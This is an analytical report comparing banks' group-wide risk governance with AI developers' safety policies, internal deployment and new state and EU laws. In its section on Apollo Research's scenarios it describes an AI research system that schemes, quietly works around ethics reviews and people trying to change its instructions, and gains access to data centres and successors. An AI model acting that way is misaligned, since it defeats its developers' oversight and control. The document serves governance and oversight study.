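The cap is some evidence that a supervisor can force a large bank to strengthen its central risk function. It hurt the whole firm, so every business head had a reason to want the problem fixed. But the bank also replaced its chief executive twice and much of its senior management during the period, so the cap probably wasn't the only cause of the improvement. The cap also took seven years to work, and it did nothing for the customers affected in the meantime.

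### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when one client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay its debts. Archegos, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, used contracts called swaps to bet on the shares of a few companies. The bank bought the shares and passed the gains and losses to Archegos, which put down a deposit, known as margin, to cover possible losses.

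The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for Credit Suisse's board and published its report in July 2021. It found that the bank had agreed in 2019 to lower the deposit on Archegos's swaps to 7.5% of their value. On a $20 billion position, that deposit is $1.5 billion. If the shares fall by a quarter before the bank can sell them, the bank loses $3.5 billion after using the deposit.

The bank's risk staff saw the danger from Archegos before it defaulted. During 2020 the bank's estimate of what it could lose on Archegos rose to more than ten times the limit for that client. Archegos also exceeded a separate limit based on a market crash scenario. A committee of senior business and risk managers discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in early March 2021. Staff had proposed a new system under which the client's deposit would rise as its positions became riskier, but Archegos kept postponing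 talks and the bank did not insist. The bank paid Archegos about $2.4 billion as the shares rose in the weeks before the default.

Paul, Weiss found no fraud or deliberate concealment by the bank's staff. The systems measured the risk well enough to show it was far over the limit. The people running the business did not want to lose the client, and the risk function did not require them to either collect more margin or reduce the positions. The group's most senior executives learned how large the problem was only in the last days.

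Accountability and challenge at Credit Suisse were weak by the FSB's indicators. But the bank needed more than braver risk managers, because a breach of the limit had no automatic effect. Each person who noticed it could reasonably assume somebody else was handling it, and the committee could ask for action without setting a date for trading to stop. Credit Suisse also earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020, very little for the risk. A proper internal charge for capital might have made the relationship look unprofitable even before anyone considered the limits.

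### AI in financial firms

Supervisors are now applying the same ideas to banks' own use of AI. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board issued a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which has twelve practices, four of them on governance of the whole organisation. In the draft, a firm's board considers AI when it sets risk appetite and might prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Firms can divide the duties along the three lines, with the second line monitoring AI risk across the firm.

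Most of this adapts familiar rules, but the Financial Stability Board also reports that some large international banks already keep a central inventory of each AI use, who is responsible for it, who approved it and what other systems it depends on. The inventory may also list the tools each agent can use. Where several units reuse the same agent, some banks record its known risks and permitted uses under the agent itself as well as under each project. A central risk officer could then quickly find which units a faulty agent affects. Some banks that use less AI keep their inventories in spreadsheets.

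Under the draft, firms should also use near misses and test results in staff training, and encourage staff to escalate concerns early. This is close to the 2014 guidance on culture, with the useful addition that staff need to recognise unusual model behaviour before they can report it.

The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents and asked firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or instructions. An inventory entry can therefore go out of date even if no one replaces the model.

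These practices are voluntary. The FSB said when it published the draft that they were not an international standard and that it had not written them to address recent risks from frontier models, although some would help with those risks. Many firms also still need to put basic governance in place. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) summarises findings that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published on 19 October. The regulator saw firms introduce AI tools before they had settled who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and adding governance later left gaps.

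### What the rules have achieved

Banks' experience supports asking for a whole-firm view of risk early. Banks have spent more than a decade trying to join up systems they built separately, and the British findings suggest that some are repeating the mistake with AI. Common names for systems, a record of what each depends on and a single place to report incidents are far easier to set up when a firm has ten systems than when it has ten thousand.

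The evidence for relying on principles alone is much weaker. BCBS 239 described what good data would look like, but supervisors let most banks miss the deadline by years without imposing a penalty as severe as Wells Fargo's asset cap. A practical drill seems a better test than a written assessment of compliance. A supervisor or board could name a risk without warning, ask for the group's total by the end of the day, and compare the answer with the units' own records a week later.

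Archegos is the harder case because a drill would have produced roughly the right answer and the bank might still have done nothing. The remedy is to decide in advance what happens when a unit breaches a limit. A unit that exceeds a serious limit could immediately lose the ability to add to its position until a named person outside the unit approves an exception with an expiry date. This rule will sometimes stop good business because a risk measure is faulty. At Credit Suisse, it would have required the people who wanted to keep trading with Archegos to justify doing so while the position was still small enough to reduce.

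## The first safety policies of AI developers and the move to internal deployment, 2023 to 2025

When AI developers began publishing safety policies in 2023, large banks had been subject to group-wide risk rules for about ten years, but the developers borrowed little from those rules. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and the early policies focused mainly on how capable a model was. They contained much less about which teams inside the company could use the model, what access they could give it, and who could stop them.

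### Three lines for an AI company

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023), an early proposal, started from the banks' methods and set out how a developer could divide its duties along the three lines model. Judging from public documents, Schuett thought that neither the big technology companies nor the smaller research labs had adopted the model, although the big companies already had internal auditors.

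His first line includes research as well as products. At a research lab, responsibility starts with the senior researchers who lead individual projects and runs up through middle managers to the chief scientist or chief technology officer. Whoever leads an experiment is therefore responsible for its risk, even if no customer sees the result.

The second line consists of a risk management team under a chief risk officer, plus legal and compliance staff. Schuett includes lawyers only if they advise, and counts them as first line if they make the decisions themselves. He was reluctant to give second-line duties to safety, ethics or policy teams because those teams rarely thought of themselves as managing risk. His third line is internal audit, which most research labs would have had to create.

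Schuett expected the model to close several kinds of gaps. A risk may have no owner because it is spread over many teams, or because two teams each assume the other is handling it. Sometimes the owner is clear but lacks the time, information or expertise to manage the risk. Some controls are documented but don't work in practice, and a board that hears only from executives has no good way to find this out.

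When teams share compute, a risk can easily end up with no owner. Suppose an infrastructure team runs a service that supplies software packages, and an evaluation team's agents misuse it. Each team may think the other is responsible, because one runs only the service and the other only the agents. The three lines model would put both teams in the first line but would not settle which of them owns the risk, so someone has to name the owner.

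Schuett acknowledged that he had found no high-quality study showing that the model reduces risk, although in a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisations used it. He also acknowledged that first-line managers often have incentives to take risks, and that second-line staff may lack the skill to challenge them or may see only what the first line chooses to show. Dividing responsibility can also weaken it, and Schuett quoted the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

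He also left risk culture out of his analysis, which looks like a serious omission after Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse. He argues for the model on the modest ground that it would plausibly uncover some gaps that would otherwise stay hidden, and that seems about right.

### What set off a review

Anthropic published the first of the developers' safety policies in September 2023. OpenAI issued a trial version of its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies planned to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to strengthen their safeguards when a model approached a set threshold.

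Much of the testing depended on "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the training methods. A model with four times the effective compute of its predecessor should be noticeably more capable, so it needs new tests.

| Developer | What triggered testing at first | What triggered it in 2025 | Who decided in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fourfold rise in effective compute, even during training, or three months of other improvements | A fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
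| OpenAI | A twofold rise in effective compute during training | A new frontier model, or a significant new agent, even one for internal use only | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | A sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning | Approach to a capability threshold, with a safety review before release and, from September, before some large internal deployments | Corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council |

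Anthropic (2023) stated that the commitments in its original policy related primarily to internal testing and development, although the policy is known as a release policy. The commitments covered misuse by the company's own staff and the possibility of a model escaping during internal use. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities were about to exceed what its containment measures could handle. For models at its third safety level, where misuse could become catastrophic, it promised to control internal use and limit which employees could see its training techniques.

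By May 2025 Anthropic had revised the policy three times. The safeguards on use in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explicitly protect against misuse by employees as well as customers. The company had also added thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. If a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to strengthen its defences against theft of the model. It would also have to write an affirmative case explaining the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them.

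That affirmative case is the part closest to a control on research teams, since a model doing a researcher's job would work within one. Anthropic listed cyberattacks among the abilities to keep investigating and did not set a similar threshold for them, because it had not yet worked out what level of ability would require stronger safeguards.

The trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four risk levels. The company could release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, but it could continue developing those that scored "high", so researchers could keep working with a model that OpenAI considered too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the levels to two. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if the company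 never plans to release it.

The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews these safeguards, is a committee of OpenAI safety leaders from several teams. It acts as a central safety function, although some of its members may also lead work that creates the risk they review. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decisions. By then, OpenAI had extended the framework to cover significant agents for internal use. But it placed several abilities that matter most inside a developer, including acting alone over long periods and undermining safeguards, in a "research" category. It had not yet developed thresholds or mature tests for these abilities.

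Google DeepMind addressed internal use more gradually. Its early framework dealt mainly with the theft and release of models. The third version, from September 2025, extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. By then the company had thresholds for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, where a model's goals differ from what its developers intended.

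METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve that companies had published. All twelve contain safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, nine contain conditions for halting a deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. METR counted an element as present whether the commitment was firm or loose. Internal use is not among the nine elements that METR compares, which suggests that the companies had not organised their policies around it.

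Under the first safety policies, a review normally began when a model had become more capable or the company wanted to deploy something new. A research team that gave an existing model write access to a training cluster, or ran it on a thousand machines instead of ten, might not trigger one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full assessment at any time, but would first have to hear about the change.

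### Why the best systems go to work inside first

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research published the first book-length study of internal deployment. They expected developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most expensive employees, so a model that can do their work may be worth more in internal use than as a product, especially if it helps build a better model that then takes over the same work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had given 2029 as his median estimate for when AI would fully automate his job.

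Competition is a second motive for keeping systems in-house. If the first company to build human-level AI takes most of the market, it gains by preventing rivals from using its best system or knowing that it exists. Apollo's extreme example was Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence and which would presumably keep everything it builds before then in-house.

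The report acknowledges that the evidence for a trend was thin. An Anthropic employee had told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The delay fits the argument, but ordinary caution or an unfinished product could also explain it. Sales help pay for the processors, which also counts against the prediction that companies will stop selling their best systems. The milder claim, that internal use comes first and includes the most sensitive work, is much easier to accept and is enough to justify oversight.

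### Two scenarios

Apollo's first scenario, loss of control over a system that does AI research, depends partly on how fast that research advances. Suppose better methods normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, a threefold gain in efficiency. If AI systems raise the yearly gain to ninefold, a normal year's progress takes six months, because 9<sup>0.5</sup> = 3. That doubles the rate of progress, although Apollo describes it as tripling. Tripling the rate would produce a gain of 3³, or 27-fold, in a year and fit a normal year's progress into four months. At either rate, developers have less time to find faults in each new system before its successor replaces it.

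The other ingredient is scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. In Apollo's example, a company tells an AI system to improve AI research, and it begins by making training three times cheaper, so the developers give it more machines and let it run larger projects alone. Each time the system quietly works around an obstacle, such as an ethics review, a legal check or a person who wants to change its instructions, the research goes faster and training rewards the behaviour. Over time it gains access to data centres, other agents and its own successors, and by the time somebody notices, the developers may be unable to revoke that access.

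By then, researchers had seen scheming only in controlled tests and, in Apollo's words, in "incompetent" forms. The long chain of steps from a helpful assistant to a system that controls its company remains conjecture. But the early steps do not require a hidden motive. If managers give a system more access because it is productive, a merely careless system will end up with the same dangerous combination of permissions.

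In the second scenario, the danger comes from people. A developer could make very fast progress through better software, without buying the extra hardware that usually alerts outsiders. It might then gain economic power that regulators and competitors notice too late. Apollo also imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the newest system, who use it for their own ends and eventually against an elected government. This might take very few people, whereas a conventional coup needs the cooperation of many, any of whom might refuse or talk.

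This scenario is more speculative, and it is hard to design oversight for it because a central safety function that reports to the chief executive offers little protection against the chief executive. Giving a small leadership group sole control of a model helps protect against careless staff but increases the risk from the leaders themselves.

### What other dangerous research has to do

Apollo looked for precedents in industries that handle dangerous things before selling them. It concentrated on germs, chemicals and pesticides because, like AI, they can spread quickly and cause harm that is hard to reverse.

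In the United States, a laboratory needs a government certificate before it may possess certain dangerous germs and toxins. It has to submit plans for security, biological safety and incident response, and the Attorney General assesses the applicant's security risk. A laboratory must register whatever the purpose of its work, even if it will never sell anything.

Pesticide makers need an experimental use permit before they test an unregistered product, and must supply results from any appropriate earlier tests. A company that wants to test-market a new chemical has to persuade the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the trial is safe. It must state the largest quantity it will make, the most people who will receive the chemical and the most who might be exposed to it.

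Aircraft and nuclear reactors also face controls before commercial use. Apollo treats them separately because their accidents are usually more local. An experimental aircraft may fly only in its designated area and away from crowded places. A test reactor needs a construction permit and an operating licence, much as a power station does.

The rule for research on new chemicals is looser. A company that makes small quantities solely for research does not have to notify the EPA, but it must review what it knows about the health risks and warn the people who may come into contact with the substance. So these industries do not all provide a precedent for requiring government permission before internal use. Their rules more consistently require somebody to assess the danger before staff are exposed to it.

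The chemical trial's limits on quantity and exposure seem especially useful for AI. A developer could, for example, approve a model for two teams, 500 simultaneous agents and one cluster, and require a new decision before anyone exceeded those limits. That would catch increases in access that the early policies could miss.

### Apollo's framework for internal deployment

Apollo's proposal first extends existing safety policies to internal use. Before any team could use a highly advanced system, the developer would test whether it can scheme and whether it could evade the company's controls. Results beyond a set threshold would trigger restrictions agreed in advance, which might include credentials that expire, separate networks, or a limit on how much critical code the system may write by itself. If the results were bad enough, the company would not deploy the system at all.

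An internal usage policy then sets out who may use the system and for what. Security researchers might have full access, while product and sales staff have little or none. Apollo applies the same rules to AI systems that use other AI systems, which matters more as agents come to outnumber employees.

Two new bodies would run the arrangement. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would carry out the tests, impose the restrictions and report the results. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report, ask for more tests if it wanted them, and decide whether the company may use the system and on what terms. The team would switch on access only after that decision. The board would preferably consist of independent outsiders, though government officials might replace them once systems become important to national security.

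Under an oversight framework, the board could review usage daily after approval, audit permissions after a near miss and call in outside experts. Dashboards would compare activity with the agreed limits, an idea Apollo takes from the controls on financial trading desks. Violations could lock a user out automatically, whereas breaches at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse did not trigger automatic lockouts.

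Apollo also wants developers to give staff and some government agencies a system card before internal use of a model begins. The card would describe the model's abilities and safety testing. Agencies might also see the usage policy and test results. The public would learn only the outline of the company's safeguards, since detailed news of progress could speed up the race between developers.

The last part is a disaster plan prepared with governments. It starts from a safety case, a structured argument that the internal use is safe enough. Apollo recommends defining an incident as anything that invalidates the safety case or weakens one of its claims. This definition suits a central safety function because it includes events that did no damage. If the safety case depends on a sandbox having no route to the internet, one blocked attempt to connect may not matter, but a successful connection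 is an incident even if the model did nothing with it.

The framework would improve on the early policies mainly by giving someone outside the research teams the power to refuse. But the same team would design the restrictions and report on whether they are adequate, so it would partly be assessing its own work. A board of outsiders would need a large staff to review the activity of thousands of agents every day. Apollo notes that outside boards are only as strong as their authority to resist being overruled or disbanded.

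The board approves one system at a time, which poses a harder problem for group-wide oversight. Ten approvals could each be sensible and still leave ten systems depending on the same service. The framework's network monitoring and permission audits might reveal this, but nobody is responsible for listing what the approved systems have in common. Because restrictions apply only after a test result triggers them, a company could go a long time without making such a list.

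### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Apollo borrowed one control from trading desks. Applying the rest of the banks' system to AI developers means accounting for three things that banks have and AI developers lack.

Banks measure most of their risks in money, so they can add up the risks from a loan in Ohio and a bond in Singapore and compare the total with their capital. AI developers measure one danger by how much a model helps a novice make a weapon and another by how much of a researcher's job it can do, and these measures can't be converted into each other. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a common unit. It would define risk levels by the added probability of a catastrophe, for example a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that could not have happened without AI.

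A developer could in principle add up such probabilities across its units, but nobody knows how to measure them. OpenAI tracks a risk in its framework only if it is "measurable", among other conditions, but the company then measures a model's ability, which is only one factor in the probability of harm.

The second difference is that banks have records of losses. Borrowers default every week, so banks can check their estimates against experience. AI developers have no such record for catastrophes caused by AI, and waiting to build one would take too long. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year and each year were independent, it would take about 30,000 catastrophe-free company-years, or 3,000 years for ten developers, to be 95% confident that the yearly chance for one company was below 0.01%. Near misses are more common and much more informative, but only if units report them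 and somebody can tell which ones could have become serious.

Banks also have a standing supervisor that can demand data, inspect them and stop them from growing. Through 2025 no AI developer had a comparable supervisor for its internal work. Developers wrote their own policies and could rewrite them. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic has since rebuilt its approach around risk reports and external review in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

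Banks' own risk management has flaws, so the differences between banks and AI developers should not be exaggerated. JPMorgan measured its risk in dollars and still halved the figure with a new model. Barings' supervisor gave it an informal concession. The loss records of 2006 contained no nationwide collapse in American house prices like the one that followed. The Basel Committee does not ask banks to express every risk in one unit either. The differences are real, but they are mainly a reason not to copy banks' probability models, which were never the most dependable part of their risk management.

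### Counting exposures without a probability of disaster

One response to the problem of units comes from how banks treat a single large borrower. The hypothetical bank in the previous section could add up its $950 million exposure to a steelmaker without estimating the chance that the steelmaker would fail, because the total was what the bank stood to lose if it did. A limit on that amount works even when the estimated chance of failure is badly wrong.

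An AI developer could measure some of its exposures in the same way, including how many agents can start a training run, how much agent activity no monitor has examined, and how many jobs depend on one service. The following figures are invented and cover one week at a small developer.

| Unit | Agent-hours | Agent-hours that no monitor examined | Agents able to start training runs | Jobs | Jobs using one package service |
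|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 40,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training | 60,000 | 3,000 | 120 | 500 | 500 |
| Evaluation | 20,000 | 12,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Infrastructure | 5,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 500 | 200 |
| Company | 125,000 | 18,000 | 190 | 4,000 | 3,600 |

Monitors examined about 86% of agent activity across the company, but only 40% in the evaluation team, which runs models with their safeguards reduced. The table also shows that 90% of jobs would be exposed if the package service failed, which no team could work out from its own row. It also shows that 40 agents in the evaluation team can start training runs, which calls for an explanation. People can reach these findings without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, or even on whether scheming is a realistic worry.

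Developers have one advantage over banks, which is that AI agents act through computers that can record what they do, while traders can make agreements in unrecorded conversations. In principle, access lists and job records already contain the data for the table, but someone still has to define "agent" and "job" the same way for every unit. Permissions can also change within hours, so a quarterly count would be out of date before the board saw it.

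Adding permissions together like dollar losses on bonds and loans would be a mistake, because permission to start a small test run is much less dangerous than permission to alter the monitoring system. Rewarding a team for having fewer permissions would also be a mistake if the team responded by merging ten narrow ones into one broad one. A record that a monitor examined some activity does not prove that it would have detected a problem. The same 190 agents also become a larger exposure when a more capable model replaces the old one, although the count does not change. Developers would still need the capability tests in their policies.

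Setting the limit is harder than counting. A bank can compare its exposure to a steelmaker with its own capital, which absorbs the loss. An AI developer has no such reserve against harm to people outside the company. The closest equivalent may be its ability to respond. If a drill shows that staff can find and stop 2,000 jobs in an hour, then 3,600 jobs on one service are more than the company can handle when that service fails. It could split the service, reduce the number of jobs or get faster at stopping them, then repeat the drill to see whether the change worked.

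## Laws and company-wide risk reports on internal use, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025, AI developers' safety policies were promises that the companies could rewrite as they liked. In September 2025, California enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report to the state on the risks of using their own models internally. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with much of the same wording, and European Union rules indirectly cover some internal use. These laws will give regulators some information about internal units, but the three American laws do not let them stop a research project for being dangerous.

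### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that train, or start to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

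An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the revenue test, so a group can't escape the law by keeping its models in a research subsidiary that sells nothing. But affiliates matter only for that test, and the other duties fall on the developer itself. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a "third party" and doesn't settle whether a sister company is one. If it is, a developer that gives a sister company access to an unreleased model has to publish a report on the model. Otherwise, the access is at most internal use, which the developer reports only in confidence.

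A large developer's framework must cover ten topics. One is how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Another is how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The company must also describe how it secures unreleased models against its own staff as well as outsiders, and how it uses internal governance to make sure it follows the rest of the framework.

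Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. If a faulty service shared by several units led to five accidents costing $300 million each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but a developer could argue that none of the five was catastrophic because each was a separate incident.

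Every three months, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The law doesn't specify how often the developer must make these assessments, so their frequency depends on the developer's own framework. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

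Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents that qualify involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it, so an evaluation team's near misses will seldom qualify. According to the legal researcher Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, even the Hugging Face break-in seemingly fell outside all three state laws.

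SB 53 also requires companies to give employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous channel for reporting dangers. The company must update these employees monthly on its response to a report and show the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it can withhold a report from any officer or director the report accuses. An infrastructure engineer without formal safety duties has no right to use this channel, but California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

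The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. Breaking its own framework counts as a violation, so a developer's lawyers have a reason to keep firm promises out of it. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York and Illinois

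The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, using the same definitions of catastrophic risk, affiliates and large developers, and the same list of ten topics. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, give its starting date as 1 January 2027.

Developers will send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks and insurers. They need the office's agreement to change the three-month schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Large developers also have to register, name their main owners, renew the registration every two years and pay for the office's work. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated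 at least partly in New York.

The new office can also write rules, so it could specify what an internal-use summary must contain without new legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over the summaries.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further because it requires outside audits. The state House passed it 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require a framework or audits until January 2028. It sets no later start date for the internal-use summaries, so it looks as though developers will have to send them to the state's emergency management agency a year before Illinois requires the framework that governs the underlying assessments.

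The auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents and everything else it reasonably needs. Its report covers whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real power. An auditor could find, for example, that research managers are free to ignore the chief safety officer. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

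An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the legislature removed that requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

The whistleblowing provisions in Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both include an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. New York lacks all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) incorrectly presents them as improvements on California's law.

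### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act grew out of product law, where duties normally begin when a company puts something on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act still covers much internal use. Its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use". Recital 97, a passage explaining the Act's purpose, says that a company that builds its own model into a system it puts into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Internal use usually involves building such a system, because a model needs tools and permissions before it can do practical work.

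Their reading is plausible, but other parts of the Act support the opposite one. The same recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, though models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A coding agent in a training team could be covered or exempt. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the key boundaries are untested.

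The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how developers of these models can comply with the EU AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and signatories use it to show the European Commission's AI Office that they comply. They agree to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. Giving a model more tools, or much more computing power to run on, can require a new assessment. Assessing risk after such changes suits internal use better than following a fixed schedule, though the developer decides whether a change is large enough to matter.

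Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes when a system is purely internal. The detailed report on a model is due when the company places the model on the market. This seems to conflict with their argument about Recital 97, since a model that counts as on the market should presumably need the detailed report too. A developer with an unreleased model has good reason to prefer the narrower reading until the AI Office rejects it.

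Of these regimes, only the Code gives detailed guidance on who should be responsible for risk inside a developer. It distinguishes oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. To show that it has divided these duties properly, a company can give oversight to a board committee and ownership to the executives who run core activities, such as the head of research. It can give support and monitoring to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development, and assurance to someone such as the head of internal audit.

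This is essentially the three lines model with a board above it. It also makes the head of research an owner of risk, a point that developers' own policies often left open. However, the duty covers each signatory's models, and the Code does not require a signatory to have one person track what all its internal units have in common.

Signatories to the Code agree to promote a healthy risk culture and can cite several indicators of it. The indicators on leadership, challenge and incentives closely resemble those the Financial Stability Board gave bank supervisors in 2014. The Code adds some that are easier to check, including anonymous surveys of whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns and evidence that people use the internal reporting channels. A board could at least use a survey to find out whether its evaluation team is much less willing to speak up than its product teams.

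| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Covers internal use? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Probably in many cases, but untested |
| Do affiliates count? | Towards the $500 million revenue test | Towards the same test | Towards the same test | No revenue test; duties fall on the model's provider |
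| Regular reports on internal use | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the office must agree to another schedule | The same, but the agency must agree to another schedule | Safety framework; detailed report when a model goes on the market |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | AI Office |
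| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check on compliance | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | AI Office can request more documents |

### The gaps that Kwon and Casper find

Kwon and Casper published their comparison in January 2026, before Illinois acted. They cover California, New York, the EU and a federal bill, and group the problems under scope, timing and information.

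The state laws require a company to review its safeguards before it uses a model extensively inside the company. The scope of this requirement is unclear, largely because neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours it runs, or how much the company relies on its work. Forty researchers running a model day and night with access to the training cluster would create more risk than a thousand employees using it to draft emails, but a developer that counted only users could still conclude that the researchers' use was not extensive.

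Assessments are difficult to time because internal systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, although the company considered each change too small to report. Different teams can also adapt a model into separate variants. After a few months, a dozen systems could share a single assessment, and the central safety function would need a list of them to know which ones the assessment still describes.

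A regulator needs to know that a system exists before it can ask for documents about it, and it can often learn this only from the company. New York's registration requirement identifies the companies but not the systems they run internally. The regulator then receives a summary without the test results behind it, so it has little to check the company's account against.

Kwon and Casper suggest several remedies without choosing between them. Duties could depend on what a system does, such as whether staff rely on it for important work or whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure. This targets the risk well but is hard for outsiders to verify. Another option is to limit the total computing power a company uses to run a model, which is easy to measure but may miss a small, dangerous project. A compute limit would also help group-wide oversight, because a company could add up one model's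 use across all its teams from records it already keeps. They also suggest logs that auditors can examine and visits by inspectors.

Illinois has since reduced the information gap, because its auditors will be able to see the evidence behind a company's statements. It hasn't done much about timing, since an auditor who comes once a year may find that the system the company assessed no longer exists.

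### The dispute over minimum content

Critics of the state laws object most strongly that an internal-use report can be almost empty. Transformer reports that a single AI Science Advisor reviews the summaries in California, and that state officials can't order a company to change what it is doing. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, told Transformer that the laws set no minimum standard for a company's safety practices. Illinois' audits will check whether a company follows its plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

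The legislature knew this, because an analysis for the California Assembly stated that the bill sets no particular standards for its disclosures. An earlier version would have made the internal-use reports public, but according to Transformer, the companies fiercely opposed this and the requirement was dropped during negotiations. Outsiders therefore can't judge the quality of the reports.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company may send a vague summary, but it risks a penalty if it calls a model safe when its own tests show the model is dangerous. Transformer therefore goes too far in concluding that companies can write almost anything they want. But someone would have to see the tests to catch a false statement, which makes the protections for employees more important.

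Flexible reporting is defensible. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois' approach to securities law, under which a government makes a company disclose information and leaves others to judge whether it is a good investment. The comparison works fairly well for published frameworks and audit summaries, but badly for confidential summaries of internal use, because investors, customers and researchers never see them. Only the state can judge those summaries, and in California one adviser is responsible for doing so.

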